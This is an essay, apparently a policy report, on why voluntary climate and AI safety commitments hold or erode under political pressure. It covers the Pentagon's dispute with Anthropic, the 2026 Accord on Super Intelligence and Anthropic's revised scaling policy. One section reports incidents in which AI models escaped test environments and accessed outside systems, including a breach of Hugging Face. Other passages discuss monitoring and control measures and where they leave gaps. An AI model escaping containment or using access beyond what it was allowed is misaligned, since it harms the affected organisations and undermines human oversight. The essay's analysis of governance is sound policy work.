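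An imaginary fund manager has joined an alliance and promised to cut its portfolio's emissions. All the numbers in this example are invented. Keeping the promise costs the manager $4 million a year. There is also a 2% chance that officials will impose a $100 million loss on it for doing so, so P is $2 million. If it broke the promise, there is a 50% chance that its clients would notice, which would cost it $16 million in lost business, so B is $8 million. The manager keeps the promise because the expected cost of doing so is $6 million, less than the $8 million expected cost of breaking it.

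Then the political climate changes, and the chance of punishment rises from 2% to 10%. The first row below shows the result. Each of the other rows changes only one feature of the first row's promise.

| Design | What changes | Cost of keeping (K + P), $m | Cost of breaking (B), $m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original joint promise | Nothing further | 4 + 10 = 14 | 8 | Breaks it |
| Individual promise | Chance of punishment falls to 3% | 4 + 3 = 7 | 8 | Keeps it |
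| Procedure instead of outcome | Direct cost falls to $1m | 1 + 10 = 11 | 8 | Breaks it |
| Outside checks | Clients are certain to notice a breach | 4 + 10 = 14 | 16 | Keeps it |
| Clients write it into contracts | Loss from a noticed breach rises to $40m | 4 + 10 = 14 | 20 | Keeps it |
| Quiet and respectable exit | Loss from a noticed breach falls to $4m | 4 + 10 = 14 | 2 | Breaks it |
| Open guidance | Chance of punishment falls to 1%, and there is no promise to break | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 | Ignores it |

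In the example, promising a procedure instead of an outcome isn't enough to save the promise, because keeping it is still too politically damaging. Something similar may have happened to the Equator Principles, if members left for political reasons. Open guidance is politically safe, but the manager will follow it only if doing so pays for itself.

A feature may change more than one term. Outside checks raise the chance that clients notice a breach, but they can also make a joint promise look more like an enforced agreement between competitors. If checks raised the chance of punishment from 10% to 13%, keeping the joint promise would cost $17 million and breaking it would cost $16 million. The same check could therefore strengthen a promise made by one company but give companies a reason to break a joint one.

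The condition is useful only if someone can estimate the costs before the firm decides. Otherwise it fits any result, because one can always say afterwards that a firm broke a promise because it was too expensive to keep. The condition also leaves out motives other than self-interest. Triodos, for example, left the banking alliance because it thought the loosened rules were too weak, which is hard to describe as an attempt to save money.

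A firm can also lower P without breaking its promise, by leaving the alliance and keeping its own target as Munich Re did.

### Did the survivors ask for too little?

These schemes may have survived mainly because they required so little. This explanation is largely persuasive for PRI, where few firms have any reason to leave because almost everyone passes and a firm can comply by writing a policy and filing a report. The asset managers' initiative also recovered only after it lowered its requirements.

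But commitments that required little did not always survive. The banking alliance promised its members no new requirements in 2022 and loosened its climate goal in 2025, and it still collapsed. Even a promise that requires little of a firm may not be worth keeping if belonging to the group exposes the firm to a lawsuit, particularly when the promise is so weak that clients no longer value it.

The Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance is the best candidate for a demanding promise that survived. Its guidance called for members to cut portfolio emissions by 22–32% by 2025 and calls for cuts of 40–60% by 2030. By late 2025, 96% of members had set interim targets, and members reported fully meeting the targets that covered 88% of the relevant assets, according to its *NZAOA 2025 Progress Report* (2025). Every member with coal investments had adopted a coal policy. Members' financed emissions fell from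 230 million tonnes in 2023 to 220 million in 2024, even though the 2024 figure included two more members.

These achievements have limits. The 88% is self-reported and applies to portfolio targets that cover $2.5 trillion, only a little over a quarter of the members' total assets. Emissions per million dollars of listed shares fell from 86 tonnes to 55 in two years, but this measure also falls whenever share prices rise. If a portfolio worth $1 million financed 86 tonnes and its value rose to $1.3 million with no other change, the figure would drop to 66 tonnes per million. The total of 220 million tonnes is less sensitive to prices, but a pension fund can lower it by selling its oil shares to another investor, and the oil company may then pollute as much as before.

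The Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance has also become more permissive. In 2024 it described its engagement targets, which cover members' efforts to influence companies and fund managers, as mandatory. In its report the next year, it only recommended the types of target that members should set. Its March 2026 rules allow for regional differences and add a category for investing in heavy emitters with credible plans to change. A member could use that category to finance a steelmaker's conversion to cleaner production, or to justify keeping its investments in companies that change very little.

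So the alliance survived with fairly demanding content, but without strict enforcement. SBTi may be a second example, since companies submit their targets to an outside check and the number of companies taking part kept growing through the worst of the backlash. We will know more about how demanding SBTi has been as the targets fall due, because a company can pass the check years before it has to cut its emissions.

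## What political pressure have AI safety commitments faced?

American officials spent 2025 treating AI safety as an obstacle to growth, and in early 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limits it had set on the use of its models. Later that year, after several companies' models had got into outside computer systems, the administration asked AI companies to promise more safety. Officials mostly attacked regulation and Anthropic, and rarely criticized the central promises of the Seoul commitments, which were to test models and publish safety frameworks.

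### The reversal of 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required agencies to undo any actions taken under the old order that might hold back American leadership in AI. The companies' voluntary 2023 commitments remained in place after the administration that had requested them left office.

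The next month, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The Seoul signatories were due to publish their frameworks by that summit, so a company that missed the deadline had little to fear from the US government.

In June the Commerce Department renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its work changed less than the new name suggests. CAISI kept testing models for dangerous abilities, and the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for more testing of national security risks and more research on understanding and controlling AI systems. A company whose framework promised such tests was therefore doing something the administration wanted.

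Officials were harsher about Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In this theory, a company warns of catastrophe and frightened legislators pass rules that burden start-ups more than a large company that can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Anthropic had supported state regulation, and established firms in other industries have sometimes gained from rules they asked for. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California law it supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes the law poorly suited to keeping out start-ups. Even if Sacks was right about the motive, he was objecting to Anthropic's lobbying, which it could have stopped while still keeping every promise in its safety framework.

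Campaign spending also targeted AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It aimed to elect candidates who favoured light regulation and defeat those who didn't. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on frontier AI safety. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Spending like Leading the Future's can make laws less likely, but it does not directly punish a company for keeping a voluntary promise.

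### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

The Pentagon dispute was different, because the government punished Anthropic for refusing to give up limits it had publicly set for itself. Those limits covered what customers may do with its model, Claude, and were separate from its safety framework. But no law required them, and Anthropic could have dropped them at any time.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar ones to Google, OpenAI and xAI. By early 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic asked to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon refused and gave the company until 27 February to agree.

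The day before the deadline, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not comply. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Such a designation keeps a supplier's products out of defence work, including other contractors' work for the Pentagon, so the supplier can lose far more than its own contract.

The government argued partly that elected officials and military commanders should decide how its AI is used, because they answer to the law and to voters and a software company does not. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in illegal surveillance and could not ask a supplier's permission during an operation. A company that can alter or withhold a model might also disable something soldiers depend on. This worry would be reasonable even if Anthropic's two limits were wise, because another supplier's limits might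 not be.

Amodei replied that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a human. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. "Any lawful use" could therefore include surveillance that legislators never considered. Anthropic also objected that the designation was meant for suppliers that might serve a foreign adversary. During the negotiations, the Pentagon had threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which is hard to reconcile with calling Claude a danger to the military.

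### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

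Taken literally, that argument applies to every company that updates its models, including those the Pentagon still uses, so something else must have distinguished Anthropic. The government could plausibly say that a supplier that has objected to certain military uses is more likely to interfere with them. But that would make the company's public limits the main evidence that it is dangerous, which comes close to punishing it for what it said. The two rulings concern different laws and so don't formally contradict each other, but they give little guidance to a company trying to learn whether it can safely set such limits.

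On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic seems to have kept both limits. It went to court rather than try to settle the dispute by accepting the Pentagon's terms. Its losses included its federal business and whatever business it lost from defence contractors, but a company of Anthropic's size could bear them. By late September, its leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Some customers may also have liked the refusal, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps just after the ban. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in.

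The limits probably restrained Anthropic more than they restrained the Pentagon. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses, but said its contract and technical safeguards ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Outsiders can't observe how the contract works in practice, so they can't tell whether those protections are as strong as the ones Anthropic wanted.

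That February, Anthropic also revised its safety framework to remove the promise to pause unilaterally. The Pentagon's demands concerned the use of Claude, so they don't explain that change. Evidently, a company that keeps one commitment under pressure may still drop another.

### Voluntary review before release

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic, other parts of the administration were becoming more interested in what new models could do. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government assess early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The agreement put CAISI, whose name no longer included "safety", in charge of the evaluations and gave it earlier access to the companies' models.

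At the start of June, Trump signed an executive order that set up an AI working group and a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, praised the order for treating frontier AI as a national security matter but warned that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

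The administration worked out the details of its AI model evaluation framework in private. On 4 August it showed a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the final version, which only companies that might take part would see. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that smaller AI companies were unhappy with this.

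Some secrecy makes sense, because attackers may learn from a detailed test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack which abilities matter, and a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass. But the government could publish who has agreed to what, and what happens when a model fails, without revealing the tests. If it does not, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has honoured the arrangement or quietly left it.

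### The incidents of summer 2026

By then AI companies were reporting that their models had done things nobody asked them to do. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

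SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) connected the August talks with these incidents. The incidents cannot have started the administration's shift, since the agreements to share models came in May. But they made the risks much easier to explain to a politician, because by September 2026 the White House could point to actual intrusions, while in 2023 the dangers were mostly predictions.

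They also gave people outside government a reason to press the companies. Duball describes a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. According to Basu, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Several AI leaders, most prominently Amodei, were meanwhile calling for slower development. Companies now had to answer for carelessness, a year after facing complaints about too much caution.

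### What the six companies signed

On 29 September 2026 Trump met technology executives at the White House and published the Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The text is held by the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents. Trump signed it, as did Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

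The idea for Trump’s AI pledge may have come from the industry. Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He then drafted the document, according to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, although both had signed the 2023 commitments.

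Each company promised four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) details. In December the companies and the government agreed on dates for these layers.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure they do not hack into systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
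| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and said they would carry them out either way.

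The Accord is more specific about checking than the 2023 commitments, since each company must have an outside auditor or evaluator and a committee of directors. It is weaker than the Seoul commitments in that none of its four layers requires a company to set a threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable, or to hold back a model that crosses one.

An audit is also limited because an auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" is comparing them with the company's own intentions. The audit would protect the public only if the controls were good enough in the first place. If a company decided to monitor a tenth of the tasks its AI agents carry out internally, and its software reliably did so, an auditor could truthfully say that the control was operating as intended, even if an agent hacked into a hospital during a task that wasn't monitored.

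No one announced any means of enforcing the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies understood that they had to police themselves. Asked about misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could respond. Duball noticed that he had left out the Federal Trade Commission, which would be an obvious agency to pursue a broken public promise because it can act against companies that deceive consumers.

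### How people received the Accord

Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Amodei and Zuckerberg, who both signed the agreement, called it a start, so they evidently expected it to change. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quoted Amodei as saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

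Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the Accord as a path toward self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), he called it "in many ways a positive step" but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI open. Another, practical argument for self-regulation is that companies know their systems better than any agency does and can change an internal control within days of an incident, whereas Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation.

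Critics mostly doubted that the companies would restrain themselves. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued for legal liability and regulation because the public suffers the harm when companies race. A company that has signed a voluntary commitment still has a reason to do a shallow safety review if that would save three months and most of the damage from a mistake would fall on other people.

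Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, supports outside audits but thinks the Accord leaves a large gap. It doesn't define independence, specify who is qualified, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or pay for a report that leaves out the most serious risks. Schellman sells this kind of assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is correct. The 2023 commitments had a similar gap.

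The administration's change of attitude also had limits. Days after the Accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He also kept supporting a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On the day of the signing, he vowed not to "stifle" AI. The White House wanted companies to control their models better without slowing down much, and it is far from obvious that they can do both.

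### Has anything happened since?

The government has at least set up a body to follow the Accord. Trump had suggested that about ten people would oversee it, and in early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had argued the Pentagon's side against Anthropic.

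The task force and the six companies met on 3 December and agreed on the dates in the table. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. That seems right, because the dates make it possible to tell when a company has broken a promise. For example, anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor.

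The deadlines are only a modest constraint, though, because they are voluntary too and, as Stan observes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meetings by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet every December deadline by forming a team, signing a contract and publishing a plan before anyone has examined a model. As of early December 2026, none of the deadlines has arrived, so the only evidence of implementation is the schedule itself and the creation of a committee to monitor it.

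### Public opinion

Voters are more worried about AI than the politics of 2025 would suggest. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) found more negative than positive views in all five surveys it compared. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

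Republicans and Democrats differ more in whether they trust the United States to regulate AI than in how much AI concerns them. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But just over half of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, compared with just over a third of Democrats. Some of that gap is probably because the president was a Republican, and it might reverse under a Democrat.

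These figures make a sustained campaign against AI safety politically risky for either party, but they do not show that voters would punish a company for weakening its safety framework. Few people have read one, and those who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may be thinking about jobs, schools or a nearby data centre. Rugaber and colleagues describe the opposition to data centres as grassroots and bipartisan, which suggests that local effects of AI can influence voters who have never heard of a capability threshold. Concern about survival may also be widespread without being strong enough to decide votes, since a person can be "somewhat concerned" about human extinction and still vote on other issues, such as petrol prices.

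### Limits on models and limits on the government

The appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation on 25 September 2026, and four days later Amodei signed the Accord at the White House. The government was treating Anthropic as a threat to national security while asking it to help set safety standards for the industry.

This is probably partly because different officials wanted different things and the summer's incidents had changed some minds. But an administration can also hold both positions consistently, because it can want models that obey and suppliers that don't object to how it uses them. The Accord calls for companies to stop their models from doing things nobody intended, which helps the government as much as any other customer. Anthropic's two limits would have stopped the government from doing something it might want to do.

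At present, a company may have little to fear from promising to test its models or guard against hacking, and much more to fear from promising to refuse a powerful customer. Officials may welcome the Seoul promise not to deploy models with intolerable risks if a model endangers the public, but resent it if the company is withholding something the military wants. They have also changed their attitude to AI safety considerably in under two years, so a company that rewrites its commitments to suit the current administration may find them out of favour again before the next election.

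## Why did AI companies rewrite their safety frameworks?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause mainly because it expected competitors to carry on without it. Politics also contributed, because the company had hoped that governments would eventually hold every developer to similar rules, and by early 2026 it no longer expected that to happen soon. Nine months later it delayed a training run even though it had dropped its general promise to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks too, but the fiercest argument has been about Anthropic's.

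### The promise to pause and its exception

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, describes it as the first framework of its kind. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable, which meant pausing if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

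Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 includes software that blocks dangerous exchanges about chemical and biological weapons, along with stronger protection for the model's weights. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above, the most demanding part of its promise, largely undefined. It planned to define them as it learned more.

The promise also had an exception, in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, of October 2024, an ordinary careless competitor would have been enough. Anthropic could now weaken its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, though it would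 then also press the US government to regulate. Anthropic widened the exception three weeks before Trump won the 2024 election, so the political reversal of 2025 can't be the reason.

Anthropic had already loosened smaller requirements while its central promise still stood. It finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models of the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. The company announced and explained each change, and some were sensible.

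### What changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop if safeguards cannot keep risk acceptable | No general promise; delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3 protections | Still binding: keep or improve those protections |
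| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at a higher capability threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Explain how the company has made the risks acceptable | A similar argument recommended for the whole industry |
| Oversight inside the company | A responsible officer and a channel for staff to report breaches | Kept |
| Risk Reports | None | Required every three to six months |
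| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Required, but the goals in it are not binding |

A Risk Report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company decided to go ahead with them. It covers released models and any internal ones that add significant risk. An outside expert must review the report in some circumstances. The Roadmap lists safety goals with dates, and Anthropic grades its own progress in public. The company weakened its commitment to add stronger safeguards later, though Williams and Freund observe that it lowered none of those already in place.

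An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the two situations in which the company still promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it loses its lead.
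- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay while doing so.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has changed its starting point. Its earlier promise was already conditional, because the footnote let it lower its strong safeguards if competitors were careless. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors are careful or far behind.

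| What Anthropic knows about close competitors | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| They have strong safeguards | Strong safeguards | Strong safeguards |
| They have weak safeguards | May lower its own | Weaker safeguards allowed |
| It can't tell | Strong safeguards | Weaker safeguards allowed |

The last row is probably the usual case, because companies can't see most of one another's security or internal testing. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often not know enough to tell whether a situation applies.

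### The company's three reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous thresholds, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone.

Anthropic had expected that it would be fairly clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that it could use this to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models began to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the test results didn't show that a novice could use the models to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

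Anthropic also had difficulty assessing whether its models could automate AI research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that crossing it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence.

Anthropic wrote that governments had moved slowly and that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. It had always expected to need government help at the higher safety levels. One company turned out to be able to meet ASL-3 on its own, but it might not be able to meet the next levels alone. RAND, a research institute, describes a security level that would stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

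These are good reasons to change the policy, but ambiguity and difficulty don't by themselves justify dropping the promise to pause. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could wait until it knows more, and Anthropic had applied ASL-3 as a precaution while it was still uncertain. Anthropic had promised to stop if it couldn't build the safeguards a model needed. To treat that inability as a reason to continue, it also has to believe that stopping while others continue would make the world less safe.

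Anthropic believes, and argues, that if a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. RogerDearnaley, in a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrates the argument with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic gets to very powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

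But a pause might also persuade other companies or governments to slow down. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Pausing would then be the better choice if it had more than a 57% chance of causing that slowdown. If Anthropic were only slightly safer than its competitors, so that their chance of a good outcome was 75%, a 25% chance of persuading the others would be enough. The case against pausing alone therefore depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors, which Anthropic is in a poor position to judge. Every other leading developer can make the same argument about itself, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

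### How much was politics?

No official is known to have asked Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, and the Pentagon dispute was about military use. The rewrite was therefore not a response to political backlash in the way that many exits from the climate alliances were. In the condition for keeping a promise (K + P < B), the expected cost of political punishment, P, hardly mattered, but K, the cost of keeping the promise, rose because a pause could mean falling behind.

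Politics mattered because if the United States had required every developer to have comparable safeguards, Anthropic could have paused development to build its own without losing the lead to a less careful American company. Scotiabank made a similar complaint about missing government policy when it gave up its 2050 climate goal.

A friendlier administration probably wouldn't have saved the promise, though. No federal law required such safeguards under Biden either, and Anthropic had widened its exception for careless competitors while he was president. Foreign developers would also have remained outside American rules. Competition was probably the main cause, and the change in Washington made it harder to believe that anyone would soon restrain it.

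Williams and Freund argue that a company that thinks only collective action can solve the problem should push hard for regulation, and they judged in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning required. Anthropic had also said that its old policy created a bad incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs or a pause.

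### Was a promise broken?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people have signed, including Nobel laureates. "Quietly" is unfair to the most important change, because Anthropic announced the new policy and explained it at length. The word better describes some smaller changes, such as the one Zhu found missing from the company's account.

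The complaint about the pause itself is harder to dismiss. A promise to stop has to be made in advance because stopping will be unattractive when the time comes. Anthropic withdrew its promise just as its models were getting hard to distinguish from ones that would trigger stricter requirements. By then it had received years of credit for the promise, much as companies' environmental ratings rose when they announced climate targets that later disappeared.

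Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it changed the text openly instead of ignoring it. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. So the company probably didn't violate its policy, but people who took its description of the policy at face value have good reason to feel misled.

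Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise to pause and followed through, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the existing risk. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered more transparency. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

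They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that stopped work because of a danger would alarm governments in a way that a long report admitting the same danger would not. They worry less than some critics, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That belief is reasonable, but it supports the critics' case, because it means the company's best-known safety promise was worth much less than the public thought.

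### Later versions, and a threshold reached

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, as the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records.

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.
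- Version 3.3 (26 May) redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It now asks whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- Version 3.4 (8 July) revised the AI research threshold again. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report, but cut the number of employees entitled to see everything from all those with regular clearance to at least 200.

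Under the current wording, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, so it can keep the commitment by discussing a pause and deciding against it.

The AI research threshold shows how hard these lines are to draw. One way to reach it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, because twice the effort doesn't always bring twice the progress. In July Anthropic added that AI assistance doesn't count if it only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, since progress would then not be about to accelerate sharply.

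Anthropic told American securities regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had reached the threshold, though a cynic might have expected it to keep editing the definition to avoid doing so. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR had reviewed the relevant section of the August Risk Report and calculated from the unredacted figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

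The older versions would have required a company in this position to have much stronger safeguards or pause. The current one requires Anthropic to pursue a list of projects, including research into unusually strong security, logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats, more alignment testing, and a Risk Report with outside review. The declaration therefore committed the company to less than it once would have, which may be why it was willing to make it. This supports Anthropic's claim that the old policy discouraged candour, though the extra candour came with weaker requirements.

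The new documents have been of some use so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August explains, claim by claim, why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own, and lists weaknesses in the argument. METR, which had access to the unredacted text, thought the public version understated how much AI progress had accelerated, and it could hardly have made that criticism without this access. But Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts from the public, and its November decision is based on forecasts.

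Anthropic has also met some of its voluntary goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed one on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. This was a research problem that the company had said it was only moderately confident of solving. Still, a company that writes its own goals can avoid any that would require it to stop.

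### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, replacing four risk grades with two thresholds, High and Critical. The new version lets OpenAI release a model that reaches High if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The original barred the release of any model rated above medium, but that rating already took safeguards into account, so the new rule may not be looser. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's severe risks.

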